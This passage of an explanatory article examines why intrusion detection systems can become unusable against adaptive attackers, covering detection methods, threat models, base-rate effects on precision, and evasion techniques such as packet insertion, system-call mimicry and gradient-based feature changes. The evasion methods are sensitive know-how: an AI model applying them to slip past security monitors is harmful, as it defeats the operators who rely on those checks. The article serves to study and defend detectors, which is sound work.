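# Why intrusion detection systems can become unusable against an adaptive adversary

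## What an intrusion detector does and how its adversary is modelled

An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a computer network or a single machine and raises an alarm when it finds signs of an attack. Organisations use it because nobody can inspect millions of events a day by hand, but a person still reads the alarms and decides how to respond. An intrusion prevention system also tries to stop the attack, for instance by cutting the connection. Administrators can usually switch that feature off, and the system then works as an ordinary IDS.

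Attackers can also study these systems and adjust their traffic accordingly. Mages, Almgren and Rohner (2022), in *Towards an information-theoretic framework of intrusion detection for composed systems*, built an example system from four detectors and simulated an attacker who could only delay packets or make them larger. They concluded that the system and its parts were vulnerable to a degree that "may render them practically unusable". How far this conclusion applies to other detectors depends on what they measure and what the adversary can do.

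### Where detectors sit and how they decide

A network-based detector reads the traffic passing one point in a network, usually at a boundary, near a firewall or router. A host-based detector runs on one machine, typically a public server or one that holds sensitive data, and monitors its logs, running processes, file accesses and configuration changes. The *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends combining the two in most environments. The guide's basic vocabulary is still in use, although the guide is old and has no successor. In 2022 NIST retired a 2012 draft revision because the comments on it no longer fitted current technologies or threat models.

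Host-based detectors can use data that never crosses the network. *SoK: Timestamps Are Not a Time Model* (2026), a survey of host-based detection, lists work on system calls (the requests a program makes to the operating system) from the 1990s onwards and a 2021 detector that applies a language model to logs. Mages and colleagues studied only network-based detectors.

Early network-based detectors searched the payload, the content that packets carry. This takes a lot of computing power and fails when the content is encrypted. Many detectors moved to using summaries of whole connections instead, such as how long a session lasted and how many bytes it carried (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021, *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*). These detectors classify each flow, meaning all the packets of one network connection, as a single item.

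The simplest way to judge an item is to compare it with signatures, which are patterns that correspond to known threats. One example in the NIST guide is an e-mail attachment named "freepics.exe", a sign of a known piece of malware. Matching is quick and works very well on threats that already have a signature, but it is easy to evade. If the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", that signature no longer matches.

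Anomaly detection instead compares activity with a profile of what is normal, which the software builds over days or weeks. If web traffic usually takes 13% of the bandwidth at the network's edge during working hours, a much larger share raises an alarm, even if the attack is new. This method also produces false alarms. For example, if a large monthly file transfer does not occur during the training period, the detector will later flag it as a deviation. Some profiles keep adjusting to new activity to stay current, but Scarfone and Mell warn that an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly enough can get the profile to include it as normal.

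A third approach trains a classifier on traffic already labelled as attack or benign. The defender can take benign examples from the organisation's ordinary traffic and attack examples from simulations or outside security feeds. In *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ennaji, De Gaspari and colleagues (2024) credit machine learning with much of the field's recent progress, because learned models find complicated relations between features and apply them to new data. Apruzzese and colleagues accept the general advantage but question whether deep learning is superior in this domain.

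These categories overlap. Much anomaly detection also uses machine learning, but without attack labels, and most products mix several methods. The NIST guide has another category, stateful protocol analysis, which compares traffic with a vendor's model of how a protocol should behave. It resembles anomaly detection, except that the profile comes from the vendor rather than the local network.

### From packets to an alarm

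Suppose an intruder has taken over a laptop inside a company and is trying passwords on a file server. (The numbers here are invented.) One attempt produces 40 packets, totalling 20,000 bytes, over 2 seconds. Software groups the packets into a flow and computes its features, which are the measurements the detector uses. These might be a duration of 2 seconds, 40 packets, a mean packet size of 500 bytes and a mean gap between packets of about 0.05 seconds.

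A detector's features limit which attacks it can detect, because no classifier can separate an attack flow from a benign flow with identical features. Mages and colleagues distinguish measurements of the flow itself, statistics that relate it to past connections, and features of the payload. A single failed login looks harmless when only its own flow is measured, but may look suspicious when past connections are included, if the same laptop has just opened two hundred similar ones.

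A detector that classifies single packets cannot be compared with one that classifies flows until their results are converted to the same unit. One convention counts a flow as malicious if it contains at least one malicious packet.

A trained classifier turns the features into a score, say 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator must set a threshold to turn the score into a decision. At a threshold of 0.8 the password attempt raises an alarm, and at 0.9 it does not. The threshold at which a detector runs is its operating point.

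The defender measures a threshold's effect by running the detector on flows whose true labels are known and counting the outcomes. The table gives invented counts for a test with 1,000 attack flows and 100,000 benign flows.

| Threshold | Attacks with alarm | Attacks missed | Benign flows with alarm | Benign flows without alarm | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 800 | 200 | 100 | 99,900 | 80% | 0.1% |
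| 0.8 | 900 | 100 | 500 | 99,500 | 90% | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 950 | 50 | 2,000 | 98,000 | 95% | 2% |

The detection rate, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of attacks that raise an alarm (900 out of 1,000 in the middle row). The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign items that raise one (500 out of 100,000). Because the two rates have different denominators, calculating precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, also requires knowing how rare attacks are.

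Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms on benign traffic. According to Scarfone and Mell, many organisations accept extra false alarms in order to miss fewer attacks, although this takes more of their analysts' time. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. Comparing two detectors' curves shows which detector is better only if one curve lies above the other throughout. Fixed rules have no threshold to adjust, so the blocklist in the system that Mages and colleagues built has a single operating point, at which it caught about 25% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 0.001%.

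Both rates depend on the traffic as well as the software. NIST (2003) pointed out that the same detector may have a different false-alarm rate in each network, partly because ordinary network-management tools can set off alarms. The rates measured in a test therefore describe one detector at one threshold on one body of traffic, and an adversary can change the traffic.

### What a threat model has to state

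A claim that a detector withstands attack means little without a threat model, which states what the adversary may change, what resources it has and what it knows. Mages and colleagues begin with a set of operations that the attacker can apply to an item without affecting its function. For example, a password-guessing tool can pause between packets and still guess passwords. Sending no passwords would also raise no alarm, but it would not count as evasion because the tool would no longer be guessing passwords.

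The attacker also has to make these changes in the traffic. Many experiments edit the feature values directly, which Apruzzese and colleagues call a feature-space attack. Outside the laboratory, the attacker cannot normally reach those values. To lengthen a flow's recorded duration, it has to change the malicious program so that the program waits, which is a problem-space attack. Features also depend on one another, so an experiment that edits one value alone can produce a flow that cannot exist. If the intruder in the example pads its 40 packets until the flow carries 25,000 bytes, the mean packet size rises from 500 to 625 bytes, so an experiment that changes the total must also change the mean.

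The perturbation budget limits how much the attacker may change. Machine learning research usually sets it as a maximum distance between the original features and the altered ones. If an attacker shifts three features, on a common scale, by 0.2, 0 and 0.1, then the ℓ0 distance is 2 (the number of features that changed), the ℓ1 distance is 0.3 (the sum of the changes) and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.2 (the largest change). Mages and colleagues found no agreement on which of these suits network traffic. They prefer to limit the bandwidth or time the change takes. That seems right, since a large change in feature space can take almost no bandwidth or time, and a small one can stop the attack from working.

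Researchers conventionally divide attackers into three categories by how much they know about the detector. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including the boundary it has learned between attacks and benign activity. A grey-box attacker knows part of this, perhaps some of the features, or the type of algorithm but not its learned settings. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the detector's inner workings.

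The term "black-box" can mislead because it often includes the ability to query the detector, that is, to send it traffic and observe the result. Apruzzese and colleagues define it that way. The attacker in *On the Evaluation of Sequential Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* (2021) controls a machine inside the network but has no information about the defences and no direct access to them. This attacker is much weaker than one who can test many variants against the detector and keep the one that works.

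A threat model should state how many queries the attacker can make and what each one returns. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) distinguishes queries that return the model's confidence score from those that return only its verdict. A score lets the attacker tell whether a change helped even when the verdict stays the same, while a verdict alone tells it something only when the verdict changes. The attacker may well get neither, since an IDS sends its alarms to the administrator. It can sometimes infer the verdict, though, when a connected system automatically blocks whatever the detector flags.

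Adversary models also differ in when the attacker acts. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the detector's training data, while in an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the input to the trained detector.

A less familiar part of the adversary model is the share of benign traffic that the adversary controls. Most robustness tests alter only attacks. Mages and colleagues also let the adversary produce harmless flows shaped to set off alarms, and set its share of benign traffic at 0%, 1%, 10% and 100%. They included this because a detector that an outsider can set off at will may be as useless as one that misses attacks.

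Their own attacker, for example, may delay packets or increase their size, but only for packets that travel in the forward direction. Delays and sizes must stay within what is possible on a network. The attacker may use up to 25% more bandwidth and 25% more attack time than the adversary used in the original data. If that limit applied to each flow separately, the password attempt could stretch from 2 seconds to 2.5 and grow from 20,000 bytes to 25,000. In the experiment, the average gap between packets rose by 23.0% and the average packet size by 8.5%, though individual flows may have changed by more.

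This attacker can make only modest changes to the traffic but knows a great deal about the detector, since the threat model is white-box and the detector's operating point stays fixed throughout. Mages and colleagues describe the threat model as minimal and use it as an example. They say a meaningful analysis would need a careful study of the permitted changes for each network layer, application and attack. For example, password guessing still works when it is delayed, whereas a flood of traffic meant to overwhelm a server may lose much of its effect when it slows down.

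### Altered attacks, new attacks and overload

An attack that a detector misses may be an altered version of one it would otherwise catch. Scarfone and Mell define evasion as changing the format or timing of malicious activity without changing its effect. The renamed attachment and the slowed-down password attempt are both examples.

Missing a new kind of attack is a different failure from evasion. Mages and colleagues use the threat model to separate the two, counting an attack as new if the permitted changes cannot produce it from earlier samples. The same traffic can therefore count as altered under a threat model that permits many changes and as new under one that permits few. Researchers measure evasion by altering attacks that the detector already handles. They can measure the detection of new attacks by leaving a whole class of attack out of the training data and checking whether the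 detector still finds it.

A detector's success at finding new attacks is little evidence that it can resist an adversary who adapts to it, and vice versa. When vendors or researchers say that anomaly detection finds unknown threats, they mean new attacks, and an adversary who knows the profile may still be able to shape a familiar attack to fit inside it. Mages and colleagues call a classifier ideally robust if no permitted change can cause a misclassification, which in their account requires only that its output stays the same for every permitted version of an item. Such a classifier might still miss every new attack. A detector that never raised an alarm would meet the consistency requirement, so a robustness result should be reported with a detection rate.

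A detector has limited processing capacity, so if traffic arrives faster than the software can handle it, some packets go unexamined, whatever they look like. An adversary can cause this overload deliberately, because some matching algorithms are fast on average but very slow on unfavourable input. A detector with excellent rates in a test on recorded traffic could still fail this way, and the fault would lie in the implementation or the hardware rather than in the rule that separates attacks from benign traffic. Mages and colleagues excluded overload and new attacks from their study, so their verdict of "practically unusable" is based only on altered traffic.

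## When a detector stops being useful to its operators

An analyst who opens an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. That depends on the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate p, the share of monitored items that are attacks.

### Calculating precision

Suppose a detector examines N items. Of these, p·N are attacks and (1 − p)·N are benign, so the detector raises p·N·TPR true alarms and (1 − p)·N·FPR false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives the precision, also known as the positive predictive value (PPV). N cancels, which leaves Bayes' rule:

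PPV = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

If a network carries a million flows a day and ten of them are attacks, p is 0.00001. Even a detector with a 99% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate would raise about ten true alarms and about a thousand false ones a day on this network, so its precision would be about 1%. The table shows how precision changes if engineers lower the false-alarm rate while the detection rate stays at 99%.

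| False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 9.9 | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 9.9 | 10 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 9.9 | 1 | 91% |

Half of the alarms are real when p·TPR equals (1 − p)·FPR. With attacks this rare and a detector that catches nearly all of them, the false-alarm rate must fall to about p to reach that point. Here that means one false alarm per 100,000 benign flows, a hundredth of the starting rate. Improving the detection rate hardly helps, because even perfect detection would add only one true alarm every ten days.

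Precision measured in a test can therefore be very misleading. In the previous section's invented test, a threshold of 0.9 produced 800 true alarms and 100 false ones, a precision of 89%, because about 1% of the test flows were attacks. With the same detection and false alarm rates, precision on the network above would be 0.8%.

The absence of an alarm is not informative either when attacks are this rare. In the example, a flow without an alarm has a 99.99999% probability of being benign, but that probability would still be 99.999% if the detector never raised an alarm.

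### Axelsson's argument

The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of judging a test by its accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. If a medical test is 99% accurate and one person in 10,000 has the disease, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. Axelsson (1999) used this arithmetic in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* to argue that false alarms, rather than missed attacks, limit what an intrusion detector can do.

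Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and one security officer, who also has other duties. Its computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so the fraction of records that come from intrusions, p, is 0.00002. If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 0.001%, about 66% of its alarms are real. With a more realistic detection rate of 70%, the figure is still 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 0.1%, only about 2% of alarms are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

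In a longer version from 2000, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson compared this requirement with published test results. The best signature-based system in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to meeting it. The anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high. Several systems missed the requirement by a factor of ten to a thousand, so in Axelsson's scenario somewhere between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would be real.

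These results are old, and Axelsson suspected that some of them overstated the detectors' performance, because the background traffic may have varied too little between training and testing. The formula still holds, but its conclusion depends on p, which Axelsson admitted was a subjective estimate. Mages and colleagues mention base rates from one in a thousand to one in ten million. Over that range, the precision of the detector in the worked example falls from 50% to 0.01%.

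### What counts as one item

A more serious objection is that p depends on what the defender counts. The same intrusion may count as thousands of packets, a few dozen flows or a single campaign. Axelsson acknowledged having "somewhat skirted the issue" by fixing the unit at ten log records, and noted that an intruder using a stolen account might affect many more.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the unit being counted. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared a very simple detector with a more sophisticated one from earlier work. In their experiment, the simple detector checked every program that ran on a machine, while the earlier one had monitored only the four programs under attack. The simple detector raised more false alarms but had a lower false-alarm rate, because they divided its false alarms by a much larger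 number of harmless program runs.

Grouping alarms also changes the unit, which sometimes helps a great deal but can also lower precision. Suppose the million flows come from 2,000 machines with 500 flows each, and one infected machine sends all ten attack flows. If the analyst investigates machines instead of flows, the base rate rises fifty-fold, to one in 2,000. But if false alarms occur at random, a benign machine has a 39% chance of at least one during the day. The analyst would have to investigate about 790 machines to find the infected one, and precision would fall to 0.13%.

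False alarms may well cluster on a few machines, though. If one faulty backup program on ten machines causes all of them, the analyst has only eleven machines to check, those ten and the infected one. The analyst could also wait until a machine has raised five alarms. If false alarms were random, only about one benign machine every three days would reach five, while the infected machine almost certainly would, so precision would be around 74%. This rule fails if the attacker spreads the ten flows over ten machines.

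The base-rate argument still holds after grouping, but its formula now applies to the grouped item, which has its own base rate, detection rate and false-alarm rate. How much grouping helps depends on where false alarms come from. This is a reason to adopt the proposal by Erbacher and colleagues (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, that researchers analyse false alarms as thoroughly as correct ones.

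Another way to handle a large number of alarms is to rank them. Mages and colleagues describe an earlier proposal that scores each combination of detector outputs by how much more likely it is under attack than under benign activity. An analyst could then start with the most suspicious alarms. The precision of the full set would stay the same, but the alarms the analyst reads would include a higher proportion of real attacks.

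### Measuring the uncertainty that a detector removes

Precision alone is a poor target for tuning a detector, because an operator can often raise it by setting a threshold so strict that almost no attack causes an alarm. *Measuring Intrusion Detection Capability* (Gu, Fogla and colleagues, 2006) uses information theory to combine false alarms, missed attacks and the base rate into one number, without requiring anyone to estimate costs.

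Let X be the true status of an item (attack or benign) and Y the detector's output (alarm or no alarm). The entropy H(X) measures, in bits, how uncertain X is before anyone looks at the output:

H(X) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once the output is known. The difference between the two is the mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). The intrusion detection capability is the share of the original uncertainty that the output removes:

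C_ID = I(X;Y) / H(X)

C_ID is 0 if the output carries no information about attacks and 1 if it settles every case. In the worked example, H(X) is about 0.00018 bits per flow and about 0.00008 bits of uncertainty remain after the detector has run, so C_ID is about 0.54. The score is this high because an alarm raises the probability of an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 100, which is a lot of information. But the analyst still has to read about a hundred false alarms for each real one.

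An example from Gu and colleagues, comparing two detectors at a base rate of one in 100,000, shows the same gap. On the network above, the first would catch 9.9 of the ten attacks and raise 2,000 false alarms a day, and the second would catch 7 and raise 1,000. The first has the higher C_ID (0.49 against 0.34) but the lower precision. The better choice for a security team surely depends on whether anybody has time to check the extra 1,000 alarms a day.

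In an experiment with real software, they ran PAYL, which looks for unusual byte frequencies in packets, and Snort, a signature-based detector, on web traffic from their campus with added attacks. PAYL caught about 10.6% of attack packets with a false-alarm rate of 0.07%. Snort caught 1.2%, partly because the tool that generated the attacks used evasion techniques against it, but its false-alarm rate was only 0.00007%. They concluded from C_ID that PAYL performed better (0.033 against 0.008). At the base rate in that test, however, these rates imply that about 15% of Snort's alarms were real and only about 0.15% of PAYL's, because PAYL caught about nine times as many attack packets but raised about a thousand times as many false alarms.

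C_ID is still useful for comparing information. Gu and colleagues' follow-up, *Towards an Information-Theoretic Framework*, extends the approach to the feature representation and proves an upper bound on C_ID. This result fits the earlier point that no classifier can separate items with identical features.

### Putting a price on mistakes

Expected cost takes the opposite approach and asks the operator to say how bad each mistake is. Suppose correct decisions cost nothing, a false alarm costs 1 unit and a missed attack costs c units. The expected cost per item is then:

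c·p·(1 − TPR) + (1 − p)·FPR

If a missed attack is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the daily loss with the detector in the worked example is about 1,100 units, where one unit is the harm of one false alarm. False alarms account for 1,000 of these units and missed attacks for 100. Without a detector, the ten daily attacks would cause a loss of 10,000 units, so the detector is well worth having despite its 1% precision. If a missed attack is only as bad as 50 false alarms, the loss is 1,005 units with the detector and 500 without it. The two losses are equal when a missed attack is as bad as about 101 false alarms, which is also the number of false alarms for each true one.

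Cárdenas and colleagues reach the same result graphically. As false alarms become more expensive or attacks rarer, the lowest-cost operating point moves down the ROC curve, until the best choice is never to raise an alarm. They write that the organisation should not use the detector at that point, and must either change its circumstances, for instance by hiring more operators, or get a better detector. They add that a government network that cannot tolerate an undetected intrusion, and has the staff to check alarms, may sensibly keep running a detector with many false alarms.

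The weakness of this method is the number c, which Gu and colleagues argue organisations mostly set subjectively because they lack good models of risk. They also criticise an older version of the formula, in which the operator may do the opposite of what the detector indicates whenever that is cheaper. For very low or very high values of c, the cost in that version no longer depends on the detector's error rates. Mages and colleagues point out that this problem disappears if the operator always follows the detector's output, as in the formula above. Even without that change, the criticism seems weaker than it first appears. When c is low enough, ignoring every alarm is the cheapest policy, so it makes sense that the quality of the alarms stops mattering.

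Using C_ID also implies a choice of costs. Cárdenas and colleagues showed that maximising it is equivalent to minimising an expected cost whose weights come from the logarithms of the probabilities. For one detector from the DARPA evaluation, the operating point that maximises C_ID implies that a missed attack is about 59 times as bad as a false alarm. The same calculation for the worked example gives a ratio of nearly 1,200, and no operator chose either number. C_ID is reasonable when nobody can estimate the costs, but an organisation with even a rough idea of them should probably use expected cost.

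### When the adversary changes the rates

All these measures take the base rate and the two error rates as given, and an adversary can influence all three. Cárdenas and colleagues set limits on this influence. Their intruder, which stands for a whole collection of attackers, knows the detector's ROC curve, its operating point, the estimated base rate and the costs. It can choose how often to attack, within bounds around the estimated p. It can make an attack undetectable with a probability of up to δβ, and make a benign event raise an alarm with a probability of up to δα. At these limits, the rates become:

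TPR′ = TPR·(1 − δβ)

FPR′ = δα + FPR·(1 − δα)

The intruder hides a share δβ of attacks, and the detector detects the remaining 1 − δβ at its usual rate. A share δα of benign events always raises an alarm, and the rest do so at the old rate.

In the worked example, if δβ is 10% and δα is 0.1%, the detection rate falls from 99% to about 89%, and the defender loses one true alarm a day. The false-alarm rate doubles to about 0.2%, which adds a thousand false alarms a day and lowers precision from 1% to 0.4%. If δα is 1%, there are about 11,000 false alarms a day and precision is below 0.1%. The low base rate makes the detector far more sensitive to interference with benign traffic than to interference with attacks, and an adversary may deliberately flood the defender with alarms.

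The worst-case base rate of attacks depends on which measure the defender cares about. An intruder can lower precision by attacking less often. At the original error rates, one attack a day instead of ten brings precision down to 0.1%. However, the defender's expected cost is usually highest when the intruder attacks as often as the bounds allow.

Under this model, operators would choose the detector, or the threshold, that performs best against the worst behaviour within the bounds. Cárdenas and colleagues tried this on system logs from the 1998 DARPA evaluation, using the simple detector that raised an alarm when a program ran with an unusually long buffer. They set the cost of a missed attack at 850 and of a false alarm at 100. The two weeks of tuning data contained 81,108 program runs and 13 attacks. The ordinary method set the threshold at a length of 399, which caught all 13 attacks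 at an expected cost of 0.028 per run. On three other weeks of data, the cost at this threshold rose to 0.069, although attacks were rarer.

They then chose the threshold again with a δβ of 10% and a δα of 0.01%. The new threshold was higher, and during tuning it had caught only 10 of the 13 attacks but raised no false alarms. The model predicted a cost of at most 0.052, and the actual cost in the three other weeks was 0.027.

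The worst-case choice worked better here, but nobody in this experiment was adapting to the detector. The rates changed because ordinary programs such as the search tool "grep" sometimes ran with long strings, and because more of the attacks stayed under the threshold. The experiment supports the method as a precaution against change in general. Against a real adversary, the guarantee depends on the values of δα and δβ, which Cárdenas and colleagues admit are hard to estimate. Setting them requires measuring how far a particular attacker can shift a particular detector's rates. Bounds that are too pessimistic can also lead the defender to a worse threshold than necessary.

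### How many alarms people can handle

Expected cost also gives the same weight to the thousandth false alarm of the day as to the first. Gu and colleagues object that the relative cost of false alarms and missed attacks changes as these errors accumulate. Suppose the analysts in the worked example can investigate 100 alarms a day and pick them at random from about 1,010. They will find about one of the ten attacks, so the organisation detects only about 10% of attacks even though the detector has a detection rate of 99%.

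There is limited evidence on how many false alarms operators will tolerate. In 2000 Axelsson knew of no experiments on how the operators of intrusion detectors cope with false alarms, and turned to research on control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies seemed to show that most operators stop trusting an alarm system by the time half of its alarms are false. Axelsson believed that a security officer would likewise learn to ignore a detector with low precision, even if there were few enough alarms to investigate them all. He thought nobody would care about the alarms by the time there were 100 false ones and two real ones a day.

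That is plausible, but it extrapolates from another kind of work. A security analyst who expects most alarms to be false may be more patient than an engineer watching a plant that normally runs well. But Axelsson also cites security lore from the 1940s that burglars do best to tackle an electronic alarm system during working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record how many alarms an analyst investigates in a shift, how many turn out to be false, and how often the analyst dismisses a real one, because none of these numbers can be calculated from a detector's error rates.

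Acting on every alarm is expensive when attackers are rare, but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, an operations research study, addresses this dilemma by proposing waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. Such a policy can make a detector more or less useful without any change to its software.

### What "unusable" can mean

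There is no agreed precision, C_ID or false-alarm rate at which a detector becomes unusable. The closest to a general threshold is Axelsson's figure of 50% false alarms, which comes from judgement and control-room studies. The detector in the worked example, which has 1% precision, would be unusable for a single officer who can check 20 alarms a day, because they would find an attack only about once every five days. But an agency that can check a thousand alarms a day, and for which a missed attack is as bad as 10,000 false alarms, would be wrong to switch it off.

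A detector's value also depends on what other detectors already catch. Suppose the agency has another detector that catches nine of the ten daily attacks and raises few false alarms. The detector with 1% precision then catches only about one additional attack a day, with the same thousand false alarms, so it is worth running only if a missed attack is at least as bad as about 1,000 false alarms, instead of 101.

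This affects how to read robustness tests such as the one by Mages and colleagues, who judge a classifier by how much performance it loses during an attack. They define performance as the reduction in uncertainty, the quantity behind C_ID, so a large loss means that the detector's output has become much less informative about which traffic is malicious. Whether the operators would then be better off without the detector depends on how many alarms they can investigate, how much harm a missed attack would do them and what else they could use.

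## How altered attacks get past a single detector

A detector classifies a representation of an attack, such as text rebuilt from packets, a list of system calls or a row of flow features, rather than the attack itself. Harmful activity can have the same representation as harmless activity, and the same attack can take many forms with different representations. To evade the detector, the attacker needs a form that still works and whose representation the detector classifies as harmless.

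In the password example, the intruder can vary the timing, the packet sizes and the order of the guesses. The intruder needs only one combination that works and that the detector misses.

### When the monitor and the target disagree

A passive network monitor copies passing packets and predicts how they will affect the machine that receives them. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that the packets do not contain enough information for this. Their effect depends on how the receiving machine handles them, which the monitor, often elsewhere on the network, can only estimate. For example, a machine that runs out of memory discards incoming packets, but the monitor cannot easily detect this and will process the packets as if they had arrived.

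An attacker can exploit differences between the packets that the monitor accepts and those that the target accepts. In an insertion attack, the monitor accepts a packet that the target rejects. If the signature is the word "ATTACK", one extra letter that only the monitor accepts leaves it with "ATXTACK", which does not match, while the target still receives "ATTACK". In what Ptacek and Newsham call an evasion attack, the target accepts a packet that the monitor rejects, so the monitor might end up with "ATTCK". Both are evasion in the broader sense, since the attack works and raises no alarm.

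The monitor has to behave exactly like the machine it protects. Insertion is possible if the monitor is more lenient than that machine, and evasion in the narrow sense is possible if it is stricter, so making the monitor stricter does not solve the problem. Sometimes matching the machine only requires fixing a bug, such as a failure to verify checksums (numbers used to detect damaged packets).

Detecting an altered attack is much harder when the protected machines differ. Ptacek and Newsham compared how six operating systems reassemble a packet from overlapping fragments. Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the older data, while the other four preferred the newer data in some arrangements. The same fragments could therefore deliver different messages to different machines. Ptacek and Newsham listed nine such ambiguities that a detector cannot resolve from the packets alone. Six depend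 on the target's operating system, two on the layout of the network and one on the target's configuration.

They tested four of the most popular commercial products and found all of them vulnerable to each class of attack. Those products are long out of date, so the test is poor evidence of how a current monitor handles a particular packet. The argument is less dated, because a passive monitor still needs outside information about the machines it protects, unless another device first rewrites ambiguous traffic so that it can be interpreted in only one way (traffic normalisation).

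### Imitating normal behaviour

A host-based detector avoids much of this guesswork because it gets a record of what is happening on the machine from the operating system. But an accurate record can still leave out whatever distinguishes an attack from normal use.

Some early host-based detectors learned which short sequences of system calls a program normally makes, and raised an alarm when they found an unfamiliar one. Suppose such a detector records pairs of calls, and that a program normally produces open–read, read–write, write–close and close–open. An attacker who has taken over the program wants to open the password file and write a new account into it. Calling write directly after open would raise an alarm, because that pair is unfamiliar. If the attacker adds a read between the two calls and ignores the result, every pair is familiar. The detector does not record which file the program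 opened, so it raises no alarm when the attacker adds the account.

Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, called this a mimicry attack and proposed a general test for whether one exists. The test compares the set of call sequences that the detector accepts with the set that achieves the attacker's goal. If any sequence belongs to both sets, the attacker can use it without being detected. Wagner and Soto confirmed the idea by working out such an attack on an existing detector.

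Mimicry fails, for example, when an attack must write to a file but the program never does so in normal use, because padding cannot make the write look familiar. The defender can shrink the accepted set by recording longer sequences or including file names. However, more of the program's legitimate activity will then fall outside the profile, and even a small increase in the false-alarm rate is a serious problem when attacks are rare. Mimicry also requires the attacker to have a good idea of what the profile contains.

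### Evasion as an optimisation problem

With a learned classifier, the accepted set is no longer a list that anyone can inspect. An attacker can instead treat evasion as a search for the smallest change that brings an attack's score below the alarm threshold. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, state the problem in this form:

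minimise δ(x′, x) subject to F(x′) = 0 and x′ ∈ D

Here x stands for the features of the original attack and x′ for those of the altered one. δ measures the distance between them, F is the detector's output (1 for an alarm, 0 for none), and D is the set of valid inputs. A perturbation budget would add an upper limit on δ.

The attacker can solve this by using the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes with each feature. As an invented example, suppose a detector calculates the score as 0.1 + 0.6u + 0.2v, where u is the mean packet size and v is the mean gap between packets, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack with u = 0.9 and v = 0.9 scores 0.82 and raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.8. The gradient is 0.6 for packet size and 0.2 for the gap, so reducing packet size lowers the score three times as much as reducing the gap by the same amount. Reducing u by 0.04 lowers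 the score to 0.796, and the detector no longer raises an alarm.

In a real neural network the gradient differs from point to point, so the attacker takes a step, recalculates the gradient and repeats. An attacker without a copy of the detector can train a substitute, called a surrogate, and hope that whatever gets past the surrogate also gets past the detector. Some tree-based detectors resist this kind of search well.

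The formula has no term for whether the attack still works. It relies on the hope that a small change in features will leave the effect intact. For actual traffic t, a fuller version would be:

find t′ ∈ T(t) such that F(r(t′)) = 0 and cost(t, t′) ≤ B

T(t) is the set of versions of the traffic t that the attacker can send and that still do the same harm. The software r turns traffic into features, and B is the attacker's budget in bandwidth, time or any other limited resource. This problem is harder because T(t) is difficult to describe and because the attacker has to work backwards through r, from features to traffic.

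This difference can determine whether evasion is possible. Suppose the attacker in the small example can pad and delay packets but cannot shrink them or speed them up. Both permitted changes raise the detector's score, so this attacker cannot evade it, even though the search over features found an evasion with a change of 0.04.

### From altered features to real traffic

An unrestricted search over features can also produce flows that cannot exist. For example, it may produce a flow with a negative round-trip time, or a UDP flow with control flags that only TCP, the other main transport protocol, uses. Some values are possible but the attacker cannot choose them, such as a round-trip time that depends on the rest of the network.

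*Adversarial Examples for Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Sheatsley, Papernot and colleagues, 2022) tested whether restrictions like these protect detectors, as the researchers expected they would. Their software derived rules from two widely used datasets by recording which values occurred with each protocol, and their attacks used only inputs that obeyed those rules. The attacks still caused misclassification more than 95% of the time, about as often as comparable attacks on image recognition. When the attacker could control only five randomly chosen features, around 50% of attempts succeeded.

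This is good evidence that ruling out obviously impossible inputs does not help the defender much, but it is weaker evidence about traffic. For a given protocol, the rules set a permitted range for each of the other features separately. They cannot express relations among those features, such as the link between total bytes and mean packet size, so a set of features can satisfy every rule and still describe an impossible flow. The rules can also be too strict, as Sheatsley and colleagues acknowledge, because they exclude combinations that the protocol allows but that never occurred in the data.

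Even if an altered flow could occur on a real network, it may no longer work as an attack. For example, a flood of traffic may become too slow to overwhelm a server. Few experiments directly examine whether altered attacks still work, but the study of cars by Longari and colleagues does.

### Altered messages inside a car

The electronic control units that run a car's systems, from the engine to the entertainment system, exchange messages over a shared network called the controller area network (CAN). CAN has no encryption or authentication, so an attacker who controls one unit can read every message and send false ones that appear to come from another unit. Longari and colleagues tested six detectors that examine the content of these messages. Four predict the next message from the previous 39. A fifth, CANdito, compresses a window of 40 messages and tries to reconstruct it, and the sixth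 does the same with one message at a time. All six raise an alarm when the real messages differ too much from the predicted or reconstructed ones.

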